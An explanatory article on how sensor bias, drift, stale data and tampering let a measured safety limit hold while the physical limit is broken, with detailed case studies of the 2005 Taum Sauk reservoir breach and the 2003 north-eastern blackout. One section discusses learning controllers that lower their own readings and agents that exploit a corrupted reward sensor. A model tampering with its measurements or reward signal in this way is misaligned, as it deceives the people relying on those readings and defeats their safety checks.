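# Sensor faults, drift and measurement tampering: how a measured safety limit can be met while the physical limit is broken

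## How a safety limit is enforced through sensor readings

A safety limit is a bound that a plant must not cross on a physical quantity such as the water level in a reservoir, the flow on a power line or the pressure in a reactor vessel. An automatic controller enforces the limit by comparing sensor readings with a threshold, so the limit holds only as long as the readings match the physical quantity.

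A cooling plant may have to keep its water below 45 degrees Fahrenheit. The control software enforces this with a rule that one sensor's highest reading over the next few minutes must not exceed 45. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule of this form, from a chiller plant that a learning system controlled in 2021. If the sensor reads 44 while the water is at 46, the controller meets the measured constraint (the rule about the sensor), but the plant breaks the physical limit (the bound on the water itself).

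### The chain from the water to the rule

A thermometer in a pipe responds to the water that touches it, which may be warmer or colder than the water the safety limit applies to. Luo and colleagues point out that even two perfectly calibrated sensors can disagree because they sit at slightly different places in the plant. Sensors also lose calibration over time. A steady difference between the reading and the true value is called bias, and a difference that grows with time is called drift. When technicians recalibrate a sensor that has drifted, its readings jump even though the water has not changed. Sensors can also stick at one value. One stuck at a plausible value such as 43 is probably more dangerous than one that returns 400, because software can automatically reject an absurd reading.

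The value then has to reach the controller, and it may arrive late or not at all. If it is missing, the software has to substitute another value. In the chiller system, when a sensor had returned nothing in the current five-minute window, the program looked back over a set period and used an earlier value. Although this is sensible for short gaps, the controller is then using a reading that was correct when the sensor took it but may no longer describe the plant.

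Many quantities have no sensor of their own and are estimated from other measurements. *Plantwide Control* (Skogestad, 2011) describes the "soft sensors" of the chemical industry, which estimate a composition or another product quality from measurements that are easier to take. Power grid operators similarly use state estimation, which combines many redundant measurements into one best estimate of voltages and flows. These estimates contain errors from both the measurements and the model used to calculate them.

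The last step, comparing the reading with the threshold, can also go wrong. Luo and colleagues found sensors whose units differed from those of the constants in the constraint definitions. If the limit is 45 degrees Fahrenheit and the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 68 degrees Fahrenheit gives a reading of 20 and passes the test. A rule about the next few minutes also needs a forecast, and a forecasting model trained on a sensor's past readings predicts that sensor's future readings, with whatever bias the sensor has.

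### What a biased sensor does at the limit

Write x for the true value, y for the reading that reaches the controller, and e for the error, so that y = x + e. With u for the limit, the physical limit is x ≤ u and the measured constraint is y ≤ u. A controller that holds its reading exactly at the limit has y = u, and the true value is then

x = u − e.

If the sensor reads 2 degrees low, the error e is −2, and the water is at 47 degrees when the reading is 45. If the sensor reads 2 degrees high, the water is at 43 degrees at the same reading, which is safe but wastes energy.

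A plant that runs far from its limit can tolerate such an error. With water at 38, a sensor that is 2 degrees low returns 36, and both the reading and the true temperature are within the limit. But running close to the limit is usually cheaper. Chilling water uses electricity, so the cheapest operation lets the water get as warm as the rule permits. Control engineers call a constraint active, or binding, when the best economic operation keeps the plant at the limiting value. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, writes that tracking and controlling these constraints is usually the most important part of running a plant economically. The active constraints change with weather, load and prices, so the same faulty sensor can be harmless in one month and put the plant over its limit in the next.

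Good control does not correct a sensor error. Many industrial controllers have integral action, which keeps adjusting the process as long as the reading differs from its target. This removes any lasting gap between the reading and the target, but does not change the gap between the reading and the actual condition of the water.

The standard remedy is a safety margin, or back-off, between the limit and the target that engineers give the controller. Skogestad's 2011 chapter gives the example of a driver who sets the cruise control to 75 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit. The back-off has to cover the measurement bias if only the average matters, plus the swings of the controlled quantity around its target if the limit must hold at every moment. If the cooling plant's sensor may read up to 2 degrees low and its controller lets the reading swing by 1 degree, the target should be 42 degrees.

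The margin, or back-off, costs the plant money. In the chapter's formula, the loss equals λ times the back-off, where λ, the Lagrange multiplier of the constraint, is the amount the plant would save if the limit moved by one unit. If a degree of warmer water saves 30 dollars an hour, a 3-degree margin costs 90 dollars an hour. Plant managers therefore have a constant reason to trim the margin, and the chapter describes the usual way to do it, which is to reduce the swings and then move the target closer to the limit. In a plant that has done this well, nearly all of the remaining margin is there to cover sensor bias, and the size of that bias is a guess. If the sensor drifts downwards by a tenth of a degree a month, it uses up a 2-degree allowance in twenty months without producing a reading that looks unusual.

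### Constraints and penalties in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, to collect more reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and the reward. In a cooling plant, the reward can be the negative of the energy used in each five-minute step, but an agent with only this reward would switch the chillers off.

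The constrained Markov decision process adds a cost and a budget for it. In the form that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give for a single constraint, the agent has to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

Here r is the reward and c the cost of taking action a in state s at step t, d is the budget, E is the expected value, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Let c be 1 in each step when the water is above 45 and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a plant whose water is always above 45 accumulates a cost of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so a budget of 1 allows a violation in roughly one step in a hundred.

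That limit applies to an average. A stricter version requires the condition to hold at every step. The survey lists grid voltages and the pressure in chemical plants among the cases that need it, because a single violation can cause a blackout or an explosion. Learning algorithms struggle to guarantee this on their own, so engineers often add a separate filter that blocks or corrects unsafe actions before they reach the equipment.

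The simpler alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the cost times a fixed weight w, and train as usual. If breaking the limit gains more reward than the penalty removes, the best policy breaks it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weight sets how much violation is traded for performance but doesn't specify the level the system has to meet. Finding a weight that produces the right level can take several full training runs, and sometimes no such weight exists. Their example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some ε smaller than 1. The right answer is the point where sin x equals ε. With a penalty of w·sin x, any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the constraint, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which keeps sin x lower than necessary and makes cos x as large as possible.

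They accept penalties for mere preferences, and they concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a constraint satisfied in training may fail on new data. In their work on cooling, Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people they worked with, and impossible to guarantee that a hard constraint would hold on future observations. They settled on a filter that discards every action for which a set of ten neural networks predicts a violation, with an extra margin where the networks disagree. The margin covers uncertainty in the forecast but not a biased sensor, because all ten networks learn from the same readings.

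Choosing between a constraint and a penalty does not correct the sensor's error. Suppose the limit is 45 degrees, the sensor reads 2 degrees low and the water stays at 47, so the reading y is 45. A penalty of w·max(0, y − 45) is then zero, however large the weight w is. A cost that counts the steps with y above 45 is also zero, while the true discounted cost is 100. Many algorithms for constrained problems raise the weight during training when the cost exceeds the budget and lower it when the cost is below the budget. If they compute the cost from the biased sensor, they lower the weight at a true temperature of 46, which is above the limit.

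An optimal agent also leaves no margin below its limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations*, prove that whenever breaking the constraint would bring more reward, the best permitted policy uses exactly its cost budget, on average over many runs. The proof allows policies that can switch between two modes. The constraint is binding, as it is in process engineering, and here that is a property of the solution that training aims for.

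Filters that enforce the limit strictly at every step have the same weakness. A common design, the control barrier function, lets a system approach its limit only at a speed that shrinks to zero as the distance does. In the simplest model of the cooling plant, the water may warm at a rate of at most k(u − x), where k is a positive constant. If the reading replaces the true value, the rule becomes k(u − y), and the water can warm to u − e, which is again 47. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built a version for erroneous state estimates and tested it on a Segway that located itself with a camera. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, object that this version may not exist where an ordinary barrier function does, and that it requires a known bound on the error. Their own method subtracts an extra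 term from the permitted speed, which preserves the original limit when errors are small but guarantees only a wider one when they are larger. In the cooling model, an extra term m lowers the temperature at which warming must stop by m/k degrees, so the method amounts to a back-off. Engineers can build the controller without knowing how large the error is, but they need a bound on it to calculate which limit the plant will keep.

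### Four ways for the error to arise

The cause of the measurement error e matters because a remedy that works against a worn sensor may be useless against deliberate tampering.

Sensor faults and drift have causes such as a loose mounting, an ageing element or a wrong constant in a conversion formula. Nobody benefits from them, and they do not adapt to countermeasures, so a second sensor of a different make or regular recalibration has a good chance of exposing them.

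With stale data, the size of the error equals the change since the last good value. If the water warms by half a degree every five minutes and the controller uses a reading that is twenty minutes old, e is −2. A stale reading is too low when the quantity is rising towards an upper limit, which is when the error matters most. While the plant is steady, the same delay causes no error, so it is easy to overlook.

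An outside attacker searches for a harmful error and can choose one that passes the usual checks, whereas a sensor fault produces a harmful value only by chance. Liu and colleagues use the same formalism for attackers and noisy sensors, in which a function replaces the true state with a false one before it reaches the agent. The plant and the true cost do not change.

The remaining source of error is the controller itself. The error then depends on the controller's action a, so y = x + e(a). The controller can bring a reading of 47 down to 45 by cooling the water, which uses energy, or by taking an action that makes e more negative, which may use none. Both satisfy the measured constraint, so an algorithm that minimises energy will settle on the one that uses less if it finds it.

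Optimisation can favour a faulty sensor without anyone intending to deceive. If one chiller has an accurate sensor and another has a sensor that reads 2 degrees low, then at a reading of 45 the first delivers water at 45 degrees and the second at 47. The second therefore appears to do the same job for less electricity. A controller that searches for the cheapest permitted setting will shift load to it, even though the fault arose by accident.

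In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) worked out the mathematics of this dependence for rewards. They distinguish the true reward in a state s, Ṙ(s), from the observed reward, R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)), where the corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. In one example, water short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then registers the maximum reward whenever the robot stands in the shower. Ordinary learning methods can cope with noise that averages out over many trials, but here every trial in the shower returns the same false maximum, so more experience only strengthens the policy of standing there.

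The same example shows why a safety margin is a weak defence here. Back-off and robust barrier functions both need a bound on the error to guarantee the physical limit. A controller that can lower its own reading by any amount will meet a target of 43 as easily as one of 45, whatever the water temperature. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming a similar bound, that true and observed reward never differ by more than some ε, but rejected it because all of their examples violate it. They also prove that if every corruption function is possible, any policy can fall short of the best achievable true reward by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. This is because every world has a counterpart with the same observed rewards and the opposite true ones, and the agent cannot tell from observation which of the two it is in. Their positive results all assume some information that the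 corruption cannot affect, such as a set of states in which the designers have made sure that the signal is right. For a cooling plant, the nearest equivalent would be a second thermometer that the controller cannot affect.

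## Taum Sauk, 2005: a reservoir overfilled while its gauges read below the limit

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by pumping water to a reservoir on top of a mountain and later letting it run back down through turbines. In 2005 its owner, the utility AmerenUE, operated it remotely and usually pumped at night. No river flows into the upper reservoir, so apart from rain, only the pumps fill it. The reservoir had no spillway to let excess water run off safely and relied on instruments to stop the pumps in time.

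On the morning of 14 December 2005, water ran over the wall of the Taum Sauk reservoir and tore a gap about 650 feet wide in the dam. The reservoir emptied within 25 minutes. The flood injured a state park superintendent and his family, according to St. Louis Public Radio's *Taum Sauk investigation now includes EPA* (2007). When the last pump stopped, the controls showed the water more than three feet below the lowest point of the wall.

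Three engineering investigations reported in 2006. Staff at the dam's regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), wrote *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006). An independent panel appointed by FERC wrote *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006). AmerenUE hired the engineering firm RIZZO for the third investigation. The three reports differ on some details but agree that the level gauges read too low and that the backup sensors were placed too high.

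### A sunken wall and a loose gauge

The dam was a ring of piled rock with a ten-foot concrete wall along its top. The top of the wall was originally 1,599 feet above sea level, but the rock beneath it settled unevenly. In November 2004, AmerenUE's surveyors measured the lowest section, panel 72, at 1,596.99 feet, which was the physical limit for the water level. The measured limit was a reading of 1,596 feet, at which the pumps had to stop, 0.99 feet below the lowest part of the wall.

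Until that autumn the gap had been about two feet. Operators read the level from a staff gauge fixed to the wall, and the wall had sunk about a foot, taking the gauge with it, so the water was at 1595 when the gauge showed 1596. This error was on the safe side, and nobody had counted it as part of the margin. New instruments installed in 2004 removed the error, but the plant kept 1596 as its normal level, so the water rose by a foot. RIZZO calls this loss of half the design margin inadvertent.

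The new gauges were pressure sensors near the bottom of the reservoir. Each measured the depth of water above it, and the controller added the height at which the sensor was supposed to hang, 1500 feet, to get the water level. If a sensor rises four feet, it has four feet less water above it, so the calculated level is four feet too low even if the sensor is well calibrated.

Three of these sensors hung inside one plastic pipe on the sloping inner face of the dam. To avoid piercing a new waterproof liner, the engineers fastened the pipe and its neighbours to two steel cables anchored at the top and bottom of the slope. RIZZO found that the turnbuckles, the threaded connectors between pipes and cables, had no locking nuts, and that workers had installed several with less than an inch of thread engaged. Turbulence probably shook them loose. The pipes could then swing sideways, and because the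 sensor cables remained fixed at the top of the wall, a bow in the pipe pulled the sensors upwards. The level records support this explanation, as Hendron and colleagues found that the readings became erratic from early August 2005, mostly while both pumps were running.

### From the September overflow to the breach

On 25 September 2005, the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the north-west corner of the wall, after the last pump had stopped at a reading of 1595.96. The water came over at panels 90 to 96, part of the stretch that gave way in December. Workers who saw the overflow had the turbines turned on to lower the water level, and later filled the gullies cut by the overflow with 79 tons of gravel. AmerenUE did not tell FERC about the overflow.

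Two days later the air was calm and the controls again showed 1596 feet. The plant superintendent and a colleague drove to a damp patch on the wall, climbed on top of their vehicle and saw the water four inches from the top of the wall. If they were at panel 72, the level was about 1596.66. Back at the plant they found one of the three sensors reading a foot higher than the other two and took it out of the average. The remaining two gave 1596.2, so they added 0.4 feet in the software and the display showed 1596.6. Because the gauge was drifting, a fixed offset could not correct it for long, though it would have been a reasonable correction for a constant bias.

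An inspection on 3 and 4 October found the cause. Parts of the support had failed and the pipes had bent, and the operators understood that this would make the readings too low. The panel dates the observation from e-mails of 7 October, the day AmerenUE lowered the final automatic stop from 1596 to 1594. A diver looked at the pipes on 11 October and said he could straighten them, but that they needed new fastenings. The materials had arrived by 23 November, but the company then had trouble scheduling the diver and a period of low water, and the repair slipped to spring 2006. In the meantime, according to FERC, staff checked the level by eye once a week.

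The indicated water level changed in physically impossible ways, so the sensors must have moved. On 11 December it rose by only 0.17 feet in twenty minutes with both pumps running, when it should have risen by nearly three feet, and then jumped 1.4 feet in one minute. At 23:20 on 13 December it dropped by 1.5 feet within a minute, again with both pumps filling the reservoir. The controller stored the rate of rise but raised no alarm when that rate was physically impossible.

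The power station had a pressure gauge on the pipe leading down from the reservoir that could have exposed the error. At 5:50 a.m. on 13 December, it showed a level of 1595.88 feet, while the reservoir sensors showed 1591.68. The pressure gauge was poorly suited to everyday use because it was less precise, gave inconsistent values while the machines ran, and had differed from the other gauges by several feet the previous summer. But it had agreed closely with the reservoir sensors early in the year, in winter and with the water at rest, so a gap of 4.2 feet deserved attention.

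Early on 14 December one pump stopped automatically at a reading a little below 1592. An operator stopped the other by hand at 5:15, at a reading of 1593.7, following instructions to finish just short of the automatic stop. FERC estimated that water had been running over panel 72 since about 4:55. The dispatcher who had ordered the pumping later testified that nothing on his large display had looked unusual, the Southeast Missourian reported. He and the controller relied on the same reading, so he could not act as an independent check.

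### Why two feet was too little

Damage along the wall suggests that the water peaked at about 1597.7, four feet above the reading. At an automatic stop of 1594, an error of −4 puts the true level at

1594 + 4 = 1598,

which is a foot above panel 72. The largest error the new setting could tolerate was 1596.99 − 1594 = 2.99 feet, with no allowance for waves. To keep the two feet of margin in the original design, AmerenUE would have had to stop the pumps at about 1591, five feet below the old setting.

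The two-foot reduction looks less careless given what staff could see. In early October they estimated the pipes' bow at three feet, and then at five or more. FERC calculated that a sideways bow of 5 feet over a length of 100 feet raises the sensors by only 0.44 feet, so two feet would have been a generous allowance if the pipes had stayed where they were. But the lift grows roughly with the square of the bow, and a bow of 17.25 feet over 119 feet raises the sensors by 4.0 feet. The fastenings had already failed and the pumps kept pushing on the pipes every night, so there was no good reason to expect the error to stay within two feet. RIZZO judged that the reduction was not conservative enough given the uncertainty.

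It is not entirely settled how much of the four feet each cause accounts for. The bow that investigators measured after the breach accounts for only 2.5 to 3 feet, though the pipes tended to straighten once the water had gone. Calibration tests also showed that software offsets would have made the sensors read about 1.5 feet low even at their design height. Hendron and colleagues report both findings but still attribute the failure to movement of the sensors, including at least two feet on the last night.

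### A backup above the top of the wall

The backup system used two conductivity probes hung near the top of the reservoir, each of which closed an electrical circuit when water touched it. The loose pipe did not affect their height, and they worked in tests after the breach. RIZZO surmises that AmerenUE saw no immediate danger in the faulty gauges because it expected these probes to stop the pumps. If so, the backup made it easier for AmerenUE to keep operating with a gauge it knew was wrong.

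The design put the probes at 1596.0 and 1596.2 feet. After the breach, investigators found them at 1597.4 and 1597.7, both above the top of panel 72. The higher one was above the tops of 33 of the wall's panels. The error was hard to notice on site because the top of the wall was at about 1598 where the probes hung, so they were still seven and four inches below it. The uneven wall misled the writer of an internal e-mail of 7 October, who reasoned that if the water had been four inches below the top of the wall on 27 September, it should have wet the lower probe, seven inches below the top. The two distances came from different parts of the wall, and the water, at 1596.66, was about nine inches below the probe.

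The software originally stopped the pumps when either probe got wet, but by December 2005 it required both to stay wet for 60 seconds. The lower probe probably got wet in the final minutes, but the upper one did not, so the condition was never met. Water touching only the lower probe triggered no alarm and was not logged.

The height of the probes mattered more than the change to the software logic. With one pump running, the water rises by about 0.75 inches a minute, so even with the altered software, probes at their design heights would have stopped the pump at about 1596.26 feet, nearly nine inches below the lowest part of the wall. With the probes at their actual, higher positions but the original logic with a ten-second delay, the pump would have stopped at about 1597.4 feet. FERC estimates that this would have kept at least 3.6 inches of water from going over. Five inches would still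 have run over panel 72, but hardly any over the section that broke, where the wall stood at about 1597.4 to 1597.5 feet. It is impossible to say whether the dam would have survived.

### Any one sensor, or both

Voting logic is the rule that combines the signals from several safety sensors. If any one sensor can stop the plant, a dead sensor does little harm, but every false signal causes a shutdown. Requiring all the sensors to agree removes most false shutdowns, but lets a single dead sensor block a necessary shutdown.

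Suppose each sensor misses one real overfilling in a hundred and gives a false signal on one night in a hundred, independently of the others. If either of two sensors can stop the pumps, they fail to stop only when both sensors miss, which happens in 1 of 10,000 overfillings (0.01 × 0.01). If both sensors must agree, a single miss keeps the pumps running, which happens in 199 of 10,000 overfillings (1 − 0.99 × 0.99). The rates of false stops are reversed, at 199 in 10,000 nights if either sensor can stop the pumps and 1 in 10,000 if both must agree. A common compromise is to use three sensors and stop the pumps when at least two signal.

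The weak assumption here is that the sensors fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that disables several sensors at once. In the third column of the table, such an event accompanies one overfilling in a thousand.

| Rule | Missed overfillings per 10,000, independent faults | The same, with a shared fault in 1 of 1,000 | Nights with a false stop per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two | 1 | 11 | 7.3 |
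| Both of two | 199 | 209 | 0.04 |
| Two of three | 3 | 13 | 0.11 |

The rare shared fault makes the either-of-two rule eleven times worse, and adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help. At Taum Sauk all the level sensors shared a pipe, so comparing them could reveal a bad sensor but not a pipe that had lifted them all. The probes shared a different fault, which was that both were set too high. Below 1597.4 feet both probes were dry, so no voting rule could have used them to stop the pumps.

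The reports disagree about whether the instruments shared a controller. RIZZO writes that one logic controller handled both sets of instruments, with no other way to trigger a shutdown if it failed. FERC describes separate controllers with one probe connected to each. If communication with one controller failed, the software would accept the other probe's signal alone. But a probe that failed while its controller still communicated would have blocked the shutdown indefinitely. A misspelled variable name also disconnected one pump's shutdown program from the probes, although that pump had stopped before the water reached them.

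False stops led to the change in logic. On 30 November 2004, two weeks after the reservoir reopened, the lower of the two top probes stopped a pump at a reading of 1595.0. The next day a contractor added the one-minute delay. In February 2005 he changed the pair of probes near the reservoir floor, which guard against draining it too far, so that both had to respond. He then did the same to the top pair, and later suggested that he may have wanted the two systems to match. But a missed stop at the top can cause a flood, which is far worse than draining the reservoir too low. FERC found no document explaining the change and no formal procedure for testing it.

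### Who raised the probes, and what the water was worth

The engineering reports establish where the probes were meant to hang and where AmerenUE's staff found them on 30 September 2005, but not who moved them or when. In a December 2004 e-mail, a contractor mentioned pulling the upper probes up to 1596.5. He could not later explain that figure, and told FERC that plant workers had made any physical changes while he altered only the software. Hendron and colleagues received no document or answer explaining the final heights. The nearest thing to a contemporary explanation is the e-mail of 7 October, which says they were chosen so that "normal wave action wouldn't cause nuisance trips". RIZZO suggests the aim was to improve plant operation, but labels this speculation.

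Stronger claims about motive came from a Missouri State Highway Patrol report, described in the press in 2007. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007) reported that the patrol's investigators said employees had effectively disabled the alarms. The Southeast Missourian (2007) gave the purpose as keeping the plant at full capacity, and reported that e-mails and interviews in the patrol's report described pressure to keep the reservoir as full as possible for profitable generation. The newspaper also reported that staff of the state's Public Service Commission later wrote that the plant's manager and a contractor had moved the probes a year before the collapse. In Breen (2006), *Report of Investigation*, one man interviewed by the patrol said that he had not adjusted the setting after December 2004 and that others could have done it in-house. The state attorney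 general brought no criminal charges on the patrol's evidence, and AmerenUE paid $15 million in a settlement with federal regulators. None of this proves that anyone knowingly accepted an overflow to earn more money.

The extra water was not worth much. One foot at the top of the 55-acre reservoir is about 1.3 per cent of its contents. Falling some 800 feet through the turbines, it generates roughly 40 megawatt-hours, which would bring in 2,000 dollars a night at an assumed 50 dollars per megawatt-hour, before the cost of pumping. That is trivial compared with the cost of a flood, but the plant could earn it every night, and for a year nothing went visibly wrong.

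The risk of needless shutdowns could explain the change even without a profit motive. At the original settings, the last pump normally stopped at 1596, which was also the height of the lower probe. Filling the reservoir therefore brought the plant close to an emergency shutdown each time, and such abrupt stops put heavy stress on the equipment. The plant had to lower its normal level or raise the probes. RIZZO argues that it should have lowered the level, so that the pumps would stop well before the water reached the probes. But that would have reduced output every day, while raising the probes had no drawback that anyone could measure at the time.

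The Public Service Commission's staff, quoted in Water Power Magazine, called the breach "entirely avoidable" because the company had known for over two months that the level sensors were unreliable. They classed it as a failure of management. RIZZO describes a related weakness in which one superintendent was responsible for both running the plant and the safety of the dam, and might have had to weigh one against the other. The firm recommended considering separating the two roles. AmerenUE afterwards set up a dam safety group with the authority to shut a plant down.

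### A limit made of concrete

Hendron and colleagues call the missing spillway a very important root cause. Each of the two pumps could deliver up to 3,000 cubic feet of water a second. In the panel's opinion, an outlet able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure, whatever the gauges showed. Water flows over a spillway once it reaches a certain height, so a spillway works without any reading, software or vote, even when the people in charge believe nothing is wrong.

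The dam was unusually vulnerable without a spillway. The water was probably only 0.2 to 0.3 feet above the wall at the section that broke, but it fell ten feet and hit the narrow crest at about 25 feet a second, washing out loose rock mixed with sand and finer material. Once erosion tips over a single 60-foot segment of such a wall, about 7,000 cubic feet a second can pour through the gap. Cabin Creek in Colorado, built at about the same time, also had no spillway on its upper reservoir, and its pumps once overfilled it too. The panel attributes that dam's survival largely to its clean, compacted rock and gentler slope. Its normal maximum water level was also nine feet below the top of its wall.

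A spillway, like a probe, has to be in the right place. At Taum Sauk, its sill would have had to be well below panel 72, and engineers would have had to check it as the dam settled. The spillway would also have limited how much the plant could store and wasted pumped water whenever the level rose too high. But to regain the last foot of storage, an operator would have had to rebuild the sill, which is much harder to do unnoticed than pulling up a cable or editing a line of code.

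## The August 2003 blackout: grid limits checked against missing and outdated data

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, a power failure spread from northern Ohio across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The two governments appointed the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force to investigate, and it published its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* in 2004. Most of the instruments in Ohio worked, unlike the gauges at Taum Sauk, which had moved. But the software that should have compared the Ohio readings with the limits either used an outdated model of the grid or had stopped running.

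The lines that failed first belonged to FirstEnergy, the utility that supplies Cleveland and Akron. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which was responsible for watching the grid across several utilities' areas and warning them of trouble.

Every line has a rating, the most power it may carry, and operators can compare the metered flow with it. Under the N-1 rule, they must also keep the grid in a state where it can lose any one line or generator without pushing another line past its emergency rating. No meter can measure whether the grid meets this rule, so operators rely on contingency analysis, in which a computer models the present grid, removes one element at a time and calculates where the power would flow instead. If the model still includes a line that has switched off, the results do not apply to the actual grid.

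### A line missing from the grid but not from the model

MISO's contingency analysis relied on a state estimator, which normally ran every five minutes. At 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements. A line belonging to the utility Cinergy was out of service, but the model still showed it in service because nobody had yet set up the automatic link for its status. An analyst corrected the model and had a good estimate at 13:00 and a contingency analysis at 13:07. He had turned off the five-minute trigger while looking for the problem, and he forgot to turn it back on before going to lunch.

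His colleagues noticed at about 14:40. The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio had touched a tree and switched off at 14:02, and the estimator did not receive its status automatically either, so it failed again. At 15:09 an engineer suspected this line, but the operator wrongly told him it was in service. He kept trying to find a solution with the line in the model until about 15:29, when the operator phoned PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and learned that it was out. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, when staff ran it by hand, and both programs were back in automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

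The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant effect on flows in FirstEnergy's area. According to the Task Force, it mattered only because it stopped MISO's state estimator from working.

The estimator's failure was visible because the measured flows contradicted the model. MISO also had a simpler tool for monitoring selected groups of lines, which gave wrong results without any sign of a fault. FirstEnergy's Harding-Chamberlin line switched off at 15:05, but the tool still treated it as in service. It therefore predicted no overload if the Hanna-Juniper line failed next, although that failure would have pushed another line past its emergency rating. MISO had received the circuit breaker signals, but its software did not use them to register the line as out of service. Its staff discovered the outage that evening when they went through the breaker log.

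### An alarm system that failed silently

FirstEnergy's operators could not watch every measurement, so they relied on alarms that sounded when a line switched off or a value passed its limit. The last valid alarm came at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled while processing an event, and new data piled up until the buffers overflowed. The server running the program failed at 14:41. The system automatically moved the program, still stalled, to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later.

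Each server failure sent an automatic page to the computer staff, who restarted the first server by 15:08. Diagnostics showed all the expected processes running, so the staff believed they had solved the problem. The alarms were still not working, but the staff did not ask the control room about them. At 15:42 an operator told them that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers". According to these times, the last alarm had come 88 minutes earlier, while *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry's reliability organisation, NERC, gives the gap as more than 90 minutes. The alarms came back only after a complete restart early the next morning.

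Nothing in the system warned FirstEnergy's operators when the alarm program failed. The absence of alarms could mean that the grid was healthy or that the program had stopped working, and the operators assumed that the grid was healthy. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility AEP called to say that Star-South Canton, a line the two companies shared, had briefly switched off five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy had no alarm for it and did not pursue the matter. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from equipment at the site, but FirstEnergy's operator repeated that he had no alarms and saw no problem. A minute later, the missing alarms led AEP to doubt its own equipment's correct records and treat them as a "fluke".

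FirstEnergy's measurements were still mostly good, and its computers kept sending them to MISO and AEP. An operator who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the screens manually, although a screen that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds took up to 59 seconds while both servers were down.

| Check that failed | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MISO's analysis of whether the grid could lose any one line or generator | 12:15 to 16:04, apart from successful manual runs at 13:07 and 15:41 | 3 hours 49 minutes |
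| FirstEnergy's alarms for lines switching off and for flows and voltages outside their limits | From 14:14 until the next morning | 1 hour 52 minutes before the cascade |

FirstEnergy also had its own contingency analysis. It was probably running, but nobody consulted it that afternoon.

Once the Harding-Chamberlin line was out, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this, but its operators did not know that the line was out, and the Hanna-Juniper line failed 26 minutes after the first. Star-South Canton followed at 15:41. The power shifted to smaller lines, which began to fail, and at 16:05:57 the Sammis-Star line switched off at about 120 per cent of its rating. By 16:13, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

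In the Task Force's simulations, cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's load, before 16:05:57 would have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy might not have managed this even with better information, because it had no automatic scheme for cutting demand and could disconnect few customers remotely. But its staff didn't know there was an emergency until about 15:45.

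### Within the rating and in a tree

The Harding-Chamberlin line was carrying 44 per cent of its rating when it short-circuited through a tree. Hanna-Juniper was at 88 per cent and Star-South Canton at 93 per cent of its emergency rating. These 345-kilovolt lines were the main routes for power into the Cleveland area, and all three were within the limit that the operators were supposed to enforce.

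The physical limit here is the distance between the wire and whatever stands below it. FirstEnergy did not measure that distance continuously and limited the current instead. Current heats the wire, which makes it expand and sag. Engineers choose a maximum temperature, often 100°C in an emergency, at which the wire still hangs high enough. They then calculate the current that would produce this temperature under an assumed air temperature and wind speed. FirstEnergy assumed an air temperature of 32°C and a wind speed of 1.9 metres per second for many of its lines. That afternoon the air was at 31°C, but the wind at some places near Akron was between 0 and 0.6 metres per second. With so little wind to cool it, a line could run hotter than calculated even though every current reading was correct.

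The wind does not explain the first failure. The heat a wire produces grows with the square of the current, so at 44 per cent of its rating Harding-Chamberlin produced only about a fifth of the heat it would have at full rating (0.44² = 0.19). The Task Force concluded that the line would not have sagged too far even in still air. The Task Force blames trees that had grown into the space below the wires, and treats sag, which accounts of the blackout often describe, as at most a contributing factor. At Harding-Chamberlin the wire hung at about 46.5 feet. Investigators found 42 feet of a felled tree, with pieces missing, and estimated that the contact had been 3 to 4 feet higher than that.

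The clearance can be written as

clearance = height of the wire − height of the tree,

where the height of the wire depends on current, air temperature and wind. The measured constraint covers only the current. A perfect meter at each end of the line would have shown 44 per cent and a safe line, whatever was growing underneath.

FirstEnergy checked the trees by flying over each line twice a year and cut them back on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry. Its notes from spring 2003 list fewer problems than those from the previous two years, perhaps because it is hard to judge from the air how far a treetop is from a wire. When the Hanna-Juniper line failed, a crew was clearing trees three spans away and saw the contact. The crew reported the wrong line, which added to the confusion because the operator could see power still flowing on that one.

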